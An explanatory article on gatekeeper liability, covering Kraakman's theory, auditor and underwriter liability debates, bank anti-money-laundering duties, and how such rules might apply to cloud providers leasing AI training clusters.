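# Gatekeeper liability and cloud compute providers

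## What gatekeeper liability is and when it is justified

Gatekeeper liability is a legal penalty on a private party that fails to prevent someone else's misconduct when it could have done so by refusing its services. Legislatures and courts have imposed it on auditors when their clients lie to investors, banks when their customers launder money, airlines when passengers travel without visas, and employers when the people they hire have no right to work. In the 2020s, researchers and governments began to consider the same role for compute providers, which rent out computing capacity, in particular the large clusters of chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models.

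Suppose the law forbids training certain kinds of AI model without a licence, and a cloud provider has leased several thousand AI chips to a customer that described itself as a medical-imaging business. Two months in, an engineer notices that all the chips are running day and night on what looks like one very large job, and that nobody at the provider knows who owns the customer. The provider can cut the customer off, report its suspicion to the authorities, or carry on and collect the rent. If it cuts off an innocent customer, it loses revenue and may be sued for breach of contract. If it carries on, it loses nothing unless the law penalises it for letting the customer finish. This penalty is called gatekeeper liability, and it is hard to work out when it does more good than harm.

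### What compute providers sell

Compute providers' products differ in how much of the work the provider does itself. In a managed service, such as a database or a ready-made AI model that answers requests over the internet, the provider installs, runs and updates the software, and the customer just uses it. Customers who want more freedom rent virtual machines, which are slices of a shared computer, and run their own programs on them. Some rent whole physical servers that they share with no one. The largest customers lease clusters of thousands of AI chips, joined by fast networking so that they can work on a single training run. These leases are usually negotiated and last months or years.

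Cloud customers range from a student renting one virtual machine to a laboratory leasing a building full of chips, and a rule that suits one may be absurd for the other. Proposals to make compute providers gatekeepers mostly target large clusters.

The word "gatekeeper" also has an unrelated meaning in European law. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest digital platforms, a gatekeeper is a company with so much market power that other businesses depend on it to reach their customers. The European Commission named Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers in this sense on 8 December 2026 (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports that the Commission chose them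 because they are the EU's largest cloud providers and "important gateways" for firms in travel, healthcare, finance and retail. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the companies have six months to comply with duties such as data portability and letting users switch between software services, or face fines of up to 10% of global turnover. These duties concern fair dealing with customers and are unrelated to policing them. If anything, they make policing harder, since refusing service is less likely to stop a customer who can easily move its work elsewhere.

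### Kraakman's definition

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman developed the theory in a 1986 paper. *Gatekeepers* asked when the law should impose liability on people who are neither mainly responsible for a wrong nor its main beneficiaries, but who might have prevented it. One form of this liability, which Kraakman named gatekeeper liability, falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the person or company committing it, called the primary wrongdoer.

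A gatekeeper stops misconduct directly, while a whistleblower reports it to an authority that decides what to do next. Kraakman drew this contrast in 1986, as Van Loo (2020) notes in *The New Gatekeepers*. Although the two roles still accomplish very different things, later writers have distinguished them less sharply because many laws now require the same company to do both. Huang (2023), in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, treats both as gatekeeping and calls them interdicting and reporting.

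An employer's liability for its staff, called vicarious liability, is different from gatekeeper liability. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, describes it as the strict liability of one party for the misconduct of another whose activities it directs. When a delivery driver runs someone over on the job, the delivery company pays, because the driver usually cannot, the company can train or dismiss the driver, and its liability builds the cost of accidents into the price of deliveries. A compute provider does not direct its customers' work, but it can withhold its service, which Kraakman treats as the gatekeeper's counterpart to the employer's threat of dismissal. The same company can be liable in both ways. It is vicariously liable for what its staff do at work, and liable as a gatekeeper when the law penalises it for hiring someone without a work permit.

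Gatekeeper liability needs more justification than liability for one's own product. If a provider's faulty software lets one customer read another's files, the provider is liable for its own failure. In a gatekeeper case, the service works as advertised and a customer uses it to do harm.

Gatekeeper liability is related to secondary liability, a broader body of law under which a person who helps or profits from another's wrong may be liable for it, even where no statute mentions gatekeepers.

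### Four conditions

The law normally deters misconduct by penalizing the primary wrongdoer, so making gatekeepers liable as well needs justification. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeper liability.

For gatekeeper liability to be justified, the misconduct must be serious, and no penalty that the state can practicably impose on the wrongdoer would deter it. The standard example is a shell company that dissolves the day after a fraud. Huang explains the problem with a model that goes back to the economist Gary Becker, in which a calculating offender compares the gain from misconduct, *g*, with the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection *p* times the sanction *s*, and goes ahead if *g* > *p* × *s*. The state can raise *s* to deter the offender, but a fine can't take more than the offender's assets *a*, so the expected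 fine can never exceed *p* × *a*.

In a hypothetical case, a company stands to gain $20 million from training a prohibited model and has a one in ten chance of being caught. A fine of $300 million should deter it, since the expected loss is $30 million. But if the company has only $50 million, its expected loss is at most $5 million, however large the fine. The state can turn to prison sentences or more inspectors, but both are costly. A gatekeeper who already deals with the offender may see the misconduct earlier and can stop it before the harm occurs. Fines also fail to deter a customer in a country whose courts will not cooperate, because the chance of it being penalized is close to zero.

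Private incentives to refuse service must also be missing or too weak. A landlord hardly needs a statute to evict a tenant who is making explosives in the kitchen, but a courier paid in advance loses nothing by delivering counterfeit handbags. Huang summarizes Kraakman as saying that suitable gatekeepers must *already* have incentives to act. This is close to the opposite of Kraakman's own wording, quoted by Zittrain, which reserves liability for cases where the market has not given firms enough reason to act. The two statements are about different things, namely how easily a firm can be recruited as an enforcer and how much liability would add. A firm with a reputation to protect is easier to recruit because the state need not push it very hard, but the more its reputation already disciplines it, the less an extra penalty adds.

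The gatekeeper must also be able and willing to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else they might go. A pharmacist can keep a controlled drug from someone without a prescription because every other lawful pharmacist will refuse too, but a hardware shop that refuses to sell a burglar a crowbar achieves little, because the burglar can buy one elsewhere. This ability to stop misconduct by refusing is called leverage, and it depends on the wrongdoer's alternatives. In a corporate example from Van Loo, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy compliance. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, but Facebook could then have hired another auditor.

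Van Loo contrasts this with large firms that regulators have told to police their own suppliers and business partners, as when oil companies must audit the operators of offshore platforms. The enforcing firm is usually the customer, and losing its business can be devastating. Compute providers are sellers, so they seem more like the auditor in this respect, though how much that matters depends on how scarce large clusters are.

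Huang adds that refusal can make things worse for everyone else. If one bank tightens its checks, some criminals move to another bank, which then tightens its own checks to get rid of them. Both banks end up spending more than is socially useful, and the criminals may still find a bank. A law that binds every provider in a market solves part of this problem, because shopping around within that market no longer helps, but it doesn't cover providers abroad.

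Finally, under the information condition, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. An airline clerk can see in seconds that a passport has expired, but a postal service would have to open every letter to find the few that contain threats. Compute providers fall somewhere between the two, depending on what they can observe of a customer's work.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties. A gatekeeper who fears a penalty will turn away some honest customers along with the dishonest ones, which is known as over-blocking. Hamdani's *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) describes a basic trade-off between the incentives that liability creates and the damage it does to the market the gatekeeper serves. The harm can also extend beyond the customers turned away. Huang gives the example of an employer who rejects everyone with a criminal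 record to avoid liability for what they might do at work. The applicants lose jobs, and their neighbourhoods suffer if some of them return to crime. A compute provider that turned down every start-up with unfamiliar foreign investors would make the same kind of mistake.

### How demanding the conditions are

Later writers have shortened the list but kept its general approach. Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, finds gatekeeper duties most useful where the wrongdoer acts intentionally or recklessly, the harm is serious, and the gatekeeper can detect and prevent it at reasonable cost. The emphasis on intention makes sense because direct penalties often fail against people who plan ahead and hide. But those people will also look for another supplier. As Kraakman noted in 1998, whether gatekeeping works against intentional misconduct depends largely on how easily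 wrongdoers can avoid honest gatekeepers.

Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, doubts that anyone can prove to a sceptic that gatekeeper liability is justified. It supplements the liability of the guilty individuals and their company, so it is worth having only if the combination deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which depends on many conditions that are hard to establish. Tuch is writing about lawyers, investment banks and accountants. Courts can usually find their clients, and the clients usually have some money. The objection is weaker where direct liability is nearly hopeless, as with an anonymous customer overseas, but the gatekeeper is then also less likely to know what it is dealing with.

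Under a related principle from the economics of law, responsibility should go to the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. This helps to choose among several possible gatekeepers. *Content Moderation and the Least Cost Avoider* (Rosenzweig 2024) applies the principle to malicious social media posts, which the poster, the platform or the internet service provider might each do something about, and concludes that significant responsibility should fall on actors other than the platforms. For a prohibited training run, the candidates would include the chip maker, the compute provider, the customer's investors and a public inspectorate.

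The cheapest avoider of deliberate misconduct is nearly always the primary wrongdoer, who need only refrain. The principle becomes useful when the law has failed to deter that person and must choose among other parties. It also doesn't account for leverage, meaning whether a party's intervention would prevent the harm. A provider may be able to detect a prohibited run at little cost, but stopping it prevents no harm if the customer can resume the run elsewhere the next morning.

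### Excluding customers and supervising them

A gatekeeper can use its power to refuse at the start of a relationship or during it. Kraakman treated these as different jobs, which Zittrain describes as the roles of bouncer and chaperone. A bouncer turns people away for simple reasons, such as having no ticket, being the wrong age, or being on a list. A chaperone has a deep and continuing relationship with the client, watches what the client does, and can influence it. An accountant who comes back every year and learns the client's business, for example, is a chaperone.

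Excluding customers is cheap and easy to standardise, but it catches only problems that are visible when they first seek service. Supervising them can catch a customer who was honest at first or lied convincingly, but it costs more and requires the gatekeeper to understand what it sees. Zittrain points out that this is natural for lawyers and accountants, whose job is to know the rules that bind their clients, but much less so for an online service that would have to judge whether everything its users post is true.

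A cluster lease gives the provider a chance to act as both bouncer and chaperone. Before signing, it can carry out customer due diligence, often called know-your-customer or KYC, by checking who the customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. Over the following months, it has a continuing contract that it can end. It may still not be a competent chaperone, because having the right to end the contract doesn't mean it knows what the customer is doing with the cluster. In the medical-imaging case, the provider skipped most of the bouncer's job and became a chaperone without planning to.

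### The rules that can bind a gatekeeper

Kraakman's conditions help to pick the gatekeeper but, as Huang observes, they give little guidance on how to hold it liable. Four kinds of liability rule recur in the law.

Under strict liability, the gatekeeper pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under a knowledge standard, it pays only if it knew of the misconduct or, in some laws, had reason to know. Under a duty to check and report, the gatekeeper must take specific steps, such as verifying a customer's identity and reporting suspicious signs to an authority, and the law punishes it for missing a step whether or not any harm follows.

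Four versions of the cluster case show how far apart the rules are.

| What happened | Strict liability | Negligence rule | Knowledge standard | Duty to check and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider checked carefully, forged papers fooled it, and the customer trained a prohibited model | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| The provider checked nothing and suspected nothing, and the customer trained the model | Liable | Liable if a reasonable check would have caught it | Not liable, unless "reason to know" is enough and there were signs to see | Liable |
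| The provider became suspicious, reported it and kept the chips running, and the customer trained the model | Liable | Depends on whether a careful provider would have stopped | Liable if the suspicion amounts to knowledge | Not liable |
| The provider checked nothing, and the customer was honest | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

These rules are less distinct in practice. Zittrain treats "know or have reason to know" as a form of negligence, and a court that readily finds reason to know will bring the knowledge and negligence rules close together. Under a pure knowledge standard, a gatekeeper can protect itself by not looking. Strict liability removes that excuse but makes the gatekeeper liable for wrongs it could not have found, which affects prices and honest customers. Lawmakers can blend the rules. Kraakman's 1998 survey describes composite regimes that use a negligence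 test to make firms monitor and investigate, and keep some strict liability in reserve so that firms still bear the cost of the harm. A safe harbour, which protects those who follow specified steps, can also soften a harsh rule.

The third row of the table separates reporting from refusing. Huang argues that the choice between them should depend on how the state pursues the primary wrongdoers. If the state catches fewer offenders but punishes them more heavily, a gatekeeper with a duty to refuse has less reason to comply, because fewer of the offenders it lets through will be discovered. The heavier punishment doesn't make refusal a stronger deterrent either, because a person who is refused has often not yet committed a punishable offence. A report can lead to the heavier punishment, which makes reporting a stronger deterrent, but the gatekeeper is also less likely to be caught if it fails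 to report, so the net effect is uncertain. Huang would favour reporting where heavier sanctions are the more promising deterrent. This argument is theoretical and assumes that gatekeepers weigh their own risk of being penalised, but it explains why a right to refuse may accomplish little on its own against a customer who can apply elsewhere.

Adding a reporting duty to an existing liability rule creates a further problem, which Tuch examines using a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels. They would require lawyers, accountants and investment banks to report suspicions to a regulator, as rules against money laundering do, and would give those who report in good faith immunity from later claims. Tuch imagines an underwriter (an investment bank that sells a company's new shares to the public) who suspects fraud early and reports it. If courts read the immunity narrowly, reporting leaves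 the underwriter worse off, because it has put on record that it saw warning signs and must now investigate harder to escape liability under the ordinary securities laws. A broad reading would give the underwriter little reason to keep investigating after it reports. Tuch still supports the proposal because a low threshold for reporting makes it harder for gatekeepers to ignore warning signs. Under a broad immunity, the cheapest option for the provider with the suspicious cluster would be to file a report and keep renting out the chips.

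## Auditors and underwriters: reputation, fees and strict liability

Much of the scholarship on gatekeeper liability is about the sale of shares and bonds. The company selling them, called the issuer, knows far more about its own finances than investors do and has a motive to exaggerate. It therefore hires an auditor to check its accounts and an underwriter to sell the securities, and either can hold up the sale by refusing to put its name to it. The issuer also pays them both, and scholars have argued since the 1980s about whether firms in this position will refuse when they should, and what the law should do if they won't.

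### Reputation as a bond

Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman gave the optimistic answer in a 1984 article, *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency*. A company that expects to sell shares again has some reason to be honest the first time, because investors who feel cheated will pay less for the next issue. Its reputation works like a bond, a sum it forfeits if its statements turn out to be false. A young company has no reputation to lose, and a failing one may no longer care about its own. Such companies can instead rely on the reputation of an auditor or investment bank, by hiring one that has been in business for decades and wants to stay in business.

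An underwriter that tells investors shares worth $25 are worth $50 earns one good fee. Once the truth comes out, investors discount everything else it sells, and its honest clients move to an underwriter that investors still trust. A firm with a thousand clients therefore has little reason to ruin its reputation for one of them. If reputation works this way, legal liability adds very little, and several scholars drew that conclusion about auditors and underwriters.

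In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), the legal scholar Frank Partnoy pointed out that most of these scholars thought reputation was too weak to keep issuers honest, yet expected it to keep gatekeepers honest. A rational firm will use up its reputation when doing so is profitable. It compares the gain from going along with a client, *G*, with the expected loss, *pL*, where *p* is the chance that investors find out and blame the firm, and *L* is the future profit it would then lose. If a dubious client is worth $10 million in extra fees, and there is a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost $150 million, the expected loss is only $7.5 million and the firm does better by signing.

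The energy trader Enron collapsed at the end of 2001, after keeping large debts and losses out of its published accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world and had as much reputation to lose as any auditor. Andersen stopped auditing public companies within a year of the collapse. *L* was therefore the entire firm, but the prospect of losing it had not stopped Andersen from approving the accounts.

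*Beyond Liability* (Cunningham 2007) collects scholars' explanations for failures like this one. One is that the reputation belongs to the firm, while a partner makes the decision. An accounting firm with $5 billion in annual revenue could lose a client that pays it $50 million, or 1% of its revenue, without much harm. But that client may provide a quarter of the revenue of the office that serves it, and the lead partner may have no other client. That partner would lose a career by refusing to sign, but would bear only a small part of the firm's loss if a scandal followed years later. A compute provider's regional sales team might be in a similar position with its largest tenant, and some providers have financial ties to the AI developers they serve.

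Consulting fees made the problem worse. A survey of 1,240 US companies, which Partnoy cites in a later article, found that they paid their auditors an average of $1.3 million a year for the audit and $3.2 million for consulting. An auditor who annoyed the management of a typical client therefore risked losing more than three times the audit fee. Cunningham's list also includes the small number of large audit firms. When only four are left and all of them have had scandals, a big company has few alternatives, and investors can do little to punish any one firm.

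Gatekeepers may also want a reputation for more than strictness. Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), studied the law firms and accountants that companies hire to design their compliance programmes and investigate their scandals. These advisers want investors and prosecutors to think they are strict, and the managers who hire them to think they are easy to work with. Managers benefit from both, since a strict-looking adviser earns the company credit with prosecutors and a lenient one doesn't trace the blame to senior management. Eckstein and Shapira think advisers can maintain both reputations because outsiders rarely learn what went wrong or who was responsible. The problem should be milder for audits of published accounts, which leave more evidence.

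Scholars work from a record that consists almost entirely of failures, because frauds that auditors quietly stop don't get reported. That record doesn't establish that reputation has no effect, though Partnoy comes close to saying so when he writes that gatekeepers did their screening "abysmally" in the decade before 2004. Enron does rule out the strong version of the theory, in which a firm can be trusted simply because it has a great deal to lose.

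### A percentage of the damages or a multiple of the fee

US law already makes gatekeepers liable for false statements in a share offering. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the issuer is strictly liable, but an underwriter or auditor can avoid liability by showing that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what it signed. This due-diligence defence makes the gatekeeper's liability a form of negligence rule. Underwriters are also protected because issuers usually promise to reimburse them for anything they have to pay.

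Partnoy proposed to abolish the defence. A gatekeeper would be strictly liable for a share of whatever the issuer pays investors in a settlement or judgment, and the gatekeeper and issuer would agree on the share in advance and publish it. An auditor that accepted 10% would owe $2 million if the issuer settled for $20 million, however well it had done the audit. The law would set a minimum, perhaps 1% to 5% or the amount of the gatekeeper's fee, and each gatekeeper would be liable only for its own part of the work. Partnoy hoped that investors would read the published percentage as a signal, because a company whose auditor accepts 20% looks safer than one whose auditor insists on the minimum.

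John Coffee, another securities scholar, also wanted strict liability for auditors, but with a limit based on fees. The auditor would act as an insurer, liable for up to a multiple of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client. Regulators would set the multiple, perhaps at ten. Coffee distrusted bargaining over percentages because the few big audit firms might all settle on the legal minimum, investors ignore such details during a bubble, and managers who plan to take risks with the accounts would rather have an auditor with little to lose. In *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, Partnoy (2004) concedes that the point about managers is serious and gives it as the reason for a legal minimum.

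Coffee's main worry was that paying a share of the damages could bankrupt an audit firm. If accounting irregularities cut a company's market value by $50 billion, a 10% share would be $5 billion. Partnoy replied that companies never pay out anything close to the full fall in their market value. The average securities class action settlement in each year from 2000 to 2002 was between about $15 million and $24 million, excluding a $3.5 billion settlement by Cendant.

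The table compares the two schemes using actual settlements from those years. It assumes a 5% share under Partnoy's scheme and a cap under Coffee's of ten times the average audit fee, which was $1.3 million.

| What the issuer pays | Auditor pays under a 5% share | Auditor pays under a cap of ten times its fee |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (the smallest settlement of 2000) | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| $24.3 million (the average in 2002) | $1.2 million | $13 million |
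| $490 million (the largest in 2002) | $24.5 million | $13 million |
| $3.5 billion (Cendant) | $175 million | $13 million |

With these figures, Coffee's rule is harsher than Partnoy's for settlements below $260 million and more lenient above that. The real gap at the bottom of the table would be narrower, because a company the size of Cendant pays much more than the average audit fee. Partnoy argues that average liability would be similar under the two schemes, but he compares Coffee's $13 million cap with the average settlement, which the *issuer* pays. The auditor's 5% share of that settlement would be about a tenth of Coffee's cap.

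Partnoy's main objection is that fees are unrelated to the size of the harm. An auditor liable for a fixed multiple of its fees would take too much care over a $100 fraud and too little over a $100 million one. His point about small frauds is unconvincing if Coffee's multiple is a ceiling on an insurance policy, because the insurer would pay only the actual loss. The objection still holds for frauds large enough to reach the ceiling, because losses above it add nothing to what the auditor pays.

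The schemes also differ in what an auditor can do about a client it distrusts. If *f* is the fee and *q* is the chance of a fraud large enough to reach Coffee's cap, the auditor's expected liability is 10 × *q* × *f*, which rises with the fee. If *q* is 5%, half of every extra dollar the auditor charges goes to cover extra liability. If *q* is above 10%, raising the fee loses money, and the auditor has to investigate the client or turn it away. Under Partnoy's percentage, the auditor can charge more and sign. Partnoy presents this as an advantage, since the scheme is meant to make gatekeepers behave more like insurers, who take bad risks at a high price. But Coffee's rule seems better here if the aim is to prevent fraud and not just to compensate people afterwards, and compensation would be a poor substitute for prevention wherever the harm is to people's safety.

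### The case for a due-diligence defence

Both proposals make even careful firms pay. Partnoy mentions a case in which managers at Aurora Foods allegedly fooled their auditors, PricewaterhouseCoopers, by disabling the accounting software and creating a second set of books. A good auditor might well miss that. Partnoy thinks the example favours strict liability, because money spent on finding such a fraud, or on arguing in court about whether the auditor should have found it, is mostly wasted. Those who want to keep the defence can answer that making an auditor pay for something it could not have prevented doesn't improve the next audit either.

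A fault-based rule may also help outsiders judge auditors. To decide whether an auditor was careless, a court has to find out what it did, and clients and investors can use the findings when they choose whom to trust. Strict liability doesn't require that inquiry. Economists usually prefer strict liability because courts find it easier to apply, but Jacob and Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, challenge that preference on the basis of the information that lawsuits produce. If reputation works poorly because outsiders seldom learn who was to blame, the expensive inquiry that Partnoy wants to eliminate has some benefit.

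The weak point of the defence is that gatekeepers do whatever will look good in their records. Partnoy complains of law firms that spend "untold hours" on due diligence and then give extremely narrow opinions. Cunningham adds that auditors have long resisted responsibility for detecting fraud, since a firm that shows it can do something may become liable for failing to do it. Cunningham would like to reward gatekeepers who catch misreporting. *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers* (Choi, 1998) had suggested a different compromise, in which certifiers would choose their own screening procedures, tell the government what they were, and accept penalties for not following them. Courts would then not have to invent the standard afterwards, but the scheme relies on clients and investors to reward firms that choose a demanding one.

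### What happens to honest clients

Gatekeepers will pass the cost of liability on to their clients under any rule. Hamdani argues that strict liability can fail for this reason, because a higher fee may drive away only law-abiding clients, even though raising fees seems like a useful way to deter wrongdoers.

Suppose a gatekeeper has 100 clients and charges each one $200,000, the cost of serving that client. Five are wrongdoers who will each cause $10 million of harm and have nothing left to pay for it. The gatekeeper is strictly liable for all of the harm and can't tell which five they are. It expects to pay $50 million, so it raises every client's fee by $500,000, to $700,000.

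The wrongdoers expect to profit from their frauds and would pay up to $5 million for the service. The honest clients get nothing for the extra money. Suppose 40 of them would pay at most $600,000, another 25 at most $800,000, another 20 at most $1.1 million, and the last 10 at most $2 million. When the first 40 leave, the gatekeeper has to spread the same $50 million over 60 clients instead of 100, so the fee rises again.

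| Clients remaining | Honest clients among them | Liability per client | Fee | Who leaves at that fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | $500,000 | $700,000 | 40 honest clients |
| 60 | 55 | $833,000 | $1.03 million | 25 honest clients |
| 35 | 30 | $1.43 million | $1.63 million | 20 honest clients |
| 15 | 10 | $3.33 million | $3.53 million | The last 10 honest clients |
| 5 | 0 | $10 million | $10.2 million | The 5 wrongdoers |

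The wrongdoers are the last to leave, a pattern economists call adverse selection. The same process drives sellers of good used cars out of a market where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. A real gatekeeper would see that no fee covers its costs and would stop offering the service without going through each round. Closing the market prevents $50 million of harm, but the honest clients lose a service that was worth $86 million to them and cost $19 million to provide, so they are $67 million worse off.

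Different numbers can easily give a better result. The fee equals the cost of service plus the harm per wrongdoer times the share of wrongdoers among the clients who stay. If every honest client would pay $700,000 or more, nobody leaves in the first round and the fee stays at its first-round level. If each wrongdoer caused only $100,000 of harm, this would add $5,000 to the fee, and few clients would notice.

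Strict liability also works if wrongdoing isn't very profitable. If the five wrongdoers had been willing to pay only $300,000, a fee slightly above that would have kept them out, and all 95 honest clients would have stayed. A competitor that undercut the fee would attract all five wrongdoers and their $50 million of harm. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that connects firms with users, some of whom the firms will harm. If the harmful firms can pay for all the harm they do, the platform doesn't need to be liable. If they can't, making it liable for the remainder gives it more reason to raise its prices and audit the firms.

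Auditing matters most when wrongdoers will pay a high price. Suppose the gatekeeper in the example can buy a check that costs $50,000 per client and catches four of the five wrongdoers without rejecting anyone honest. Checking all 100 clients costs $5 million and saves $40 million in liability, so a strictly liable gatekeeper will do it without instruction from a court or regulator. It then spreads the cost of the checks and the one remaining $10 million loss over 96 clients. The fee comes to about $356,000, which every honest client is willing to pay. Strict liability destroyed the market when the gatekeeper could not tell its clients apart, but with the check it removes most of the wrongdoers.

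In this example, limiting liability to a small percentage of the harm also weakens the incentive to check. If the gatekeeper owes only 5% of the harm, the addition to each fee falls from $500,000 to $25,000 and no honest customer leaves. But the checks still cost $5 million and now save the gatekeeper only $2 million, so it won't make them. It would have to bear at least 12.5% of the harm for the checks to pay for themselves. A negligence rule that required the checks would do better on both counts. The gatekeeper would make them, charge about $252,000 and owe nothing for the wrongdoer who got through. However, that wrongdoer's victims would go uncompensated, and a court would have to know that these were the right checks to require.

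The harm that legislators worry about could be far larger than the rent a compute provider collects on any cluster. Full strict liability would therefore be tolerable only if providers could sort customers by risk accurately and cheaply. It would be hardest on small customers, who couldn't afford much of a price increase.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Liability leaves the basic conflict of interest in place, since the client still chooses and pays the gatekeeper. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of changing this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the outside auditors who measured their pollution, much as companies do with financial auditors.

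The researchers randomly assigned some plants to a new system and compared them with plants that stayed in the old one. Plants in the new system could not choose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid from a central fund. Other inspectors also repeated some of the measurements (a "back-check"), so an auditor who made up a reading ran a real risk of being caught.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of plants as compliant. The plants they audited then cut their pollution. This last finding matters most for gatekeeping, because an honest report is of little use if the polluter keeps polluting as much as before.

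The experiment is also better evidence than Enron about the effect of having the client pay. A scandal may reflect an unusually bad auditor or an unusually clever client, whereas random assignment made the two groups of plants alike apart from the new rules. The comparison can't show how much each change contributed. An auditor who no longer depends on the plant for work has less reason to lie, and one who expects a back-check has more reason to measure properly, but these plants got both changes at once.

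Chimney smoke is also unusually easy to check, because a second inspector can measure it again with the same instruments. Someone re-examining a company's accounts, or a customer's use of a cluster, has to rely much more on records that the client controls. Central payment may carry over better to cloud computing. Nobody would assign cloud customers to providers at random, but a regulator could choose and pay the outside inspectors who check a provider's work.

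### Several gatekeepers on one deal

A large share offering has an auditor, an underwriter and at least two law firms. Tuch argues in *Multiple Gatekeepers* that each of them sees part of the company and relies on the others for the rest. He argues that earlier scholars overlooked this and wrote as if there were one gatekeeper, or as if each of several could stop a fraud alone.

Suppose a company inflates its sales by shipping goods to distributors in December under private letters that let them return everything in January. Its lawyers have read the letters but don't know how the company accounts for the sales. The auditor has seen the sales but not the letters. The underwriter has seen neither and relies on the lawyers and the auditor. All three may have worked carefully within their own fields and may have a good due-diligence defence. Partnoy's scheme could also be hard to apply here,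 because it limits each gatekeeper's liability to losses connected with its own role, and the three would argue about whose role the losses fell under.

When gatekeepers rely on each other's work, most of the benefit of having several can be lost. If three gatekeepers each catch 60% of frauds and work independently, only 6.4% of frauds get past all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the second and third accept the first one's findings, 40% get through, so investors are no better protected than with one gatekeeper, even though the client pays for three reviews.

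Splitting liability among gatekeepers can weaken their incentive to prevent harm. If one further check would cost $4 million and prevent $9 million of harm, a single gatekeeper liable for all the harm would pay for it. But if three gatekeepers share the liability equally, each would save only $3 million by paying for the check, so none would. Holding each one liable for the full amount would restore the incentive, but then all three might pay for the same check. Tuch compares them to joint tortfeasors, people who together cause one injury, and suggests reforming the securities laws to compel them to cooperate.

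In later work Tuch proposes that gatekeepers on the same deal share information with one another. A duty to report suspicions, like the one banks have, wouldn't be enough in the December case, because nobody has a suspicion to report. The lawyers have seen only an ordinary-looking letter and the auditor only a month of good sales, and the fraud becomes visible only when someone puts the two together.

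## Banks: customer checks and suspicious activity reports

Banks must already report suspicious activity, a duty like the one proposed for securities lawyers and underwriters. Cash is bulky and conspicuous, so criminals with large profits need bank accounts. Since the 1980s, governments have required banks to watch for these criminals. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of powerful governments, sets the international standards, and more than 180 countries have committed to them. In the US, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces the main statute, the Bank Secrecy Act. American plans for identifying cloud customers later drew on these rules.

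### From opening an account to filing a report

When a company asks a US bank for an account, the bank must identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it. FinCEN wrote this duty into its Customer Due Diligence Rule in 2016, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The company's name and registration number aren't enough, because anyone can hold an account through a shell company, which has no real business and can be bought for a few hundred dollars.

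Next the bank rates the customer's risk. A local dentist needs little checking, but a consultancy registered in a country known for corruption, with government officials among its clients, should have to give more proof of its identity and the source of its money. Under this "risk-based approach", the bank decides how much checking each customer needs.

Once the account is open, the bank monitors its transactions and files two main kinds of report. It automatically files a currency transaction report for any cash transaction above $10,000. Launderers know the threshold and split their deposits to stay below it, so in 1996 the US added the suspicious activity report. A bank files one when something looks wrong, such as a run of deposits just under $10,000. The law leaves "suspicious" vague so that launderers can't plan around a fixed rule.

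The bank must not tell the customer about a suspicious activity report, or reveal anything that would show one exists, but it can ask where the money came from. In September 2026 US regulators confirmed that a bank may also tell a customer that it closed an account over suspected fraud, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains. Filing a report doesn't by itself oblige the bank to close the account.

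Regulators can penalise a bank for a deficient compliance programme without proving that anyone laundered money through it. They often find the deficiency by reviewing past transactions that now seem suspicious and asking why the bank didn't report them. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations. The fine was FinCEN's largest against a broker-dealer and its second against UBS Financial Services. A month earlier, Swedbank had agreed to pay New York's regulator $50 million for withholding information from an investigation, a violation that didn't depend on what its customers had done.

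Penalties can be much larger. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists more than $1.3 billion in penalties from three orders, against TD Bank, the cash carrier Brink's and a casino. In the same year, financial firms and other businesses filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, the latter up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for the calendar year, a little over half of them from banks and credit unions.

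### What US regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have been cutting routine paperwork while keeping large penalties for wilful misconduct. In April 2026 FinCEN and three banking agencies proposed to judge compliance programmes by their effectiveness, and the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. Under the proposal, once a bank had set up a proper programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious deficiencies in running it (FinCEN, 2026). FinCEN also accepted that no bank can detect every illicit transaction (Greenberg Traurig, *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*). If regulators adopt these rules, the duty to check and report will move closer to a negligence rule, because they would be less likely to act against a bank with a reasonable programme over an isolated mistake.

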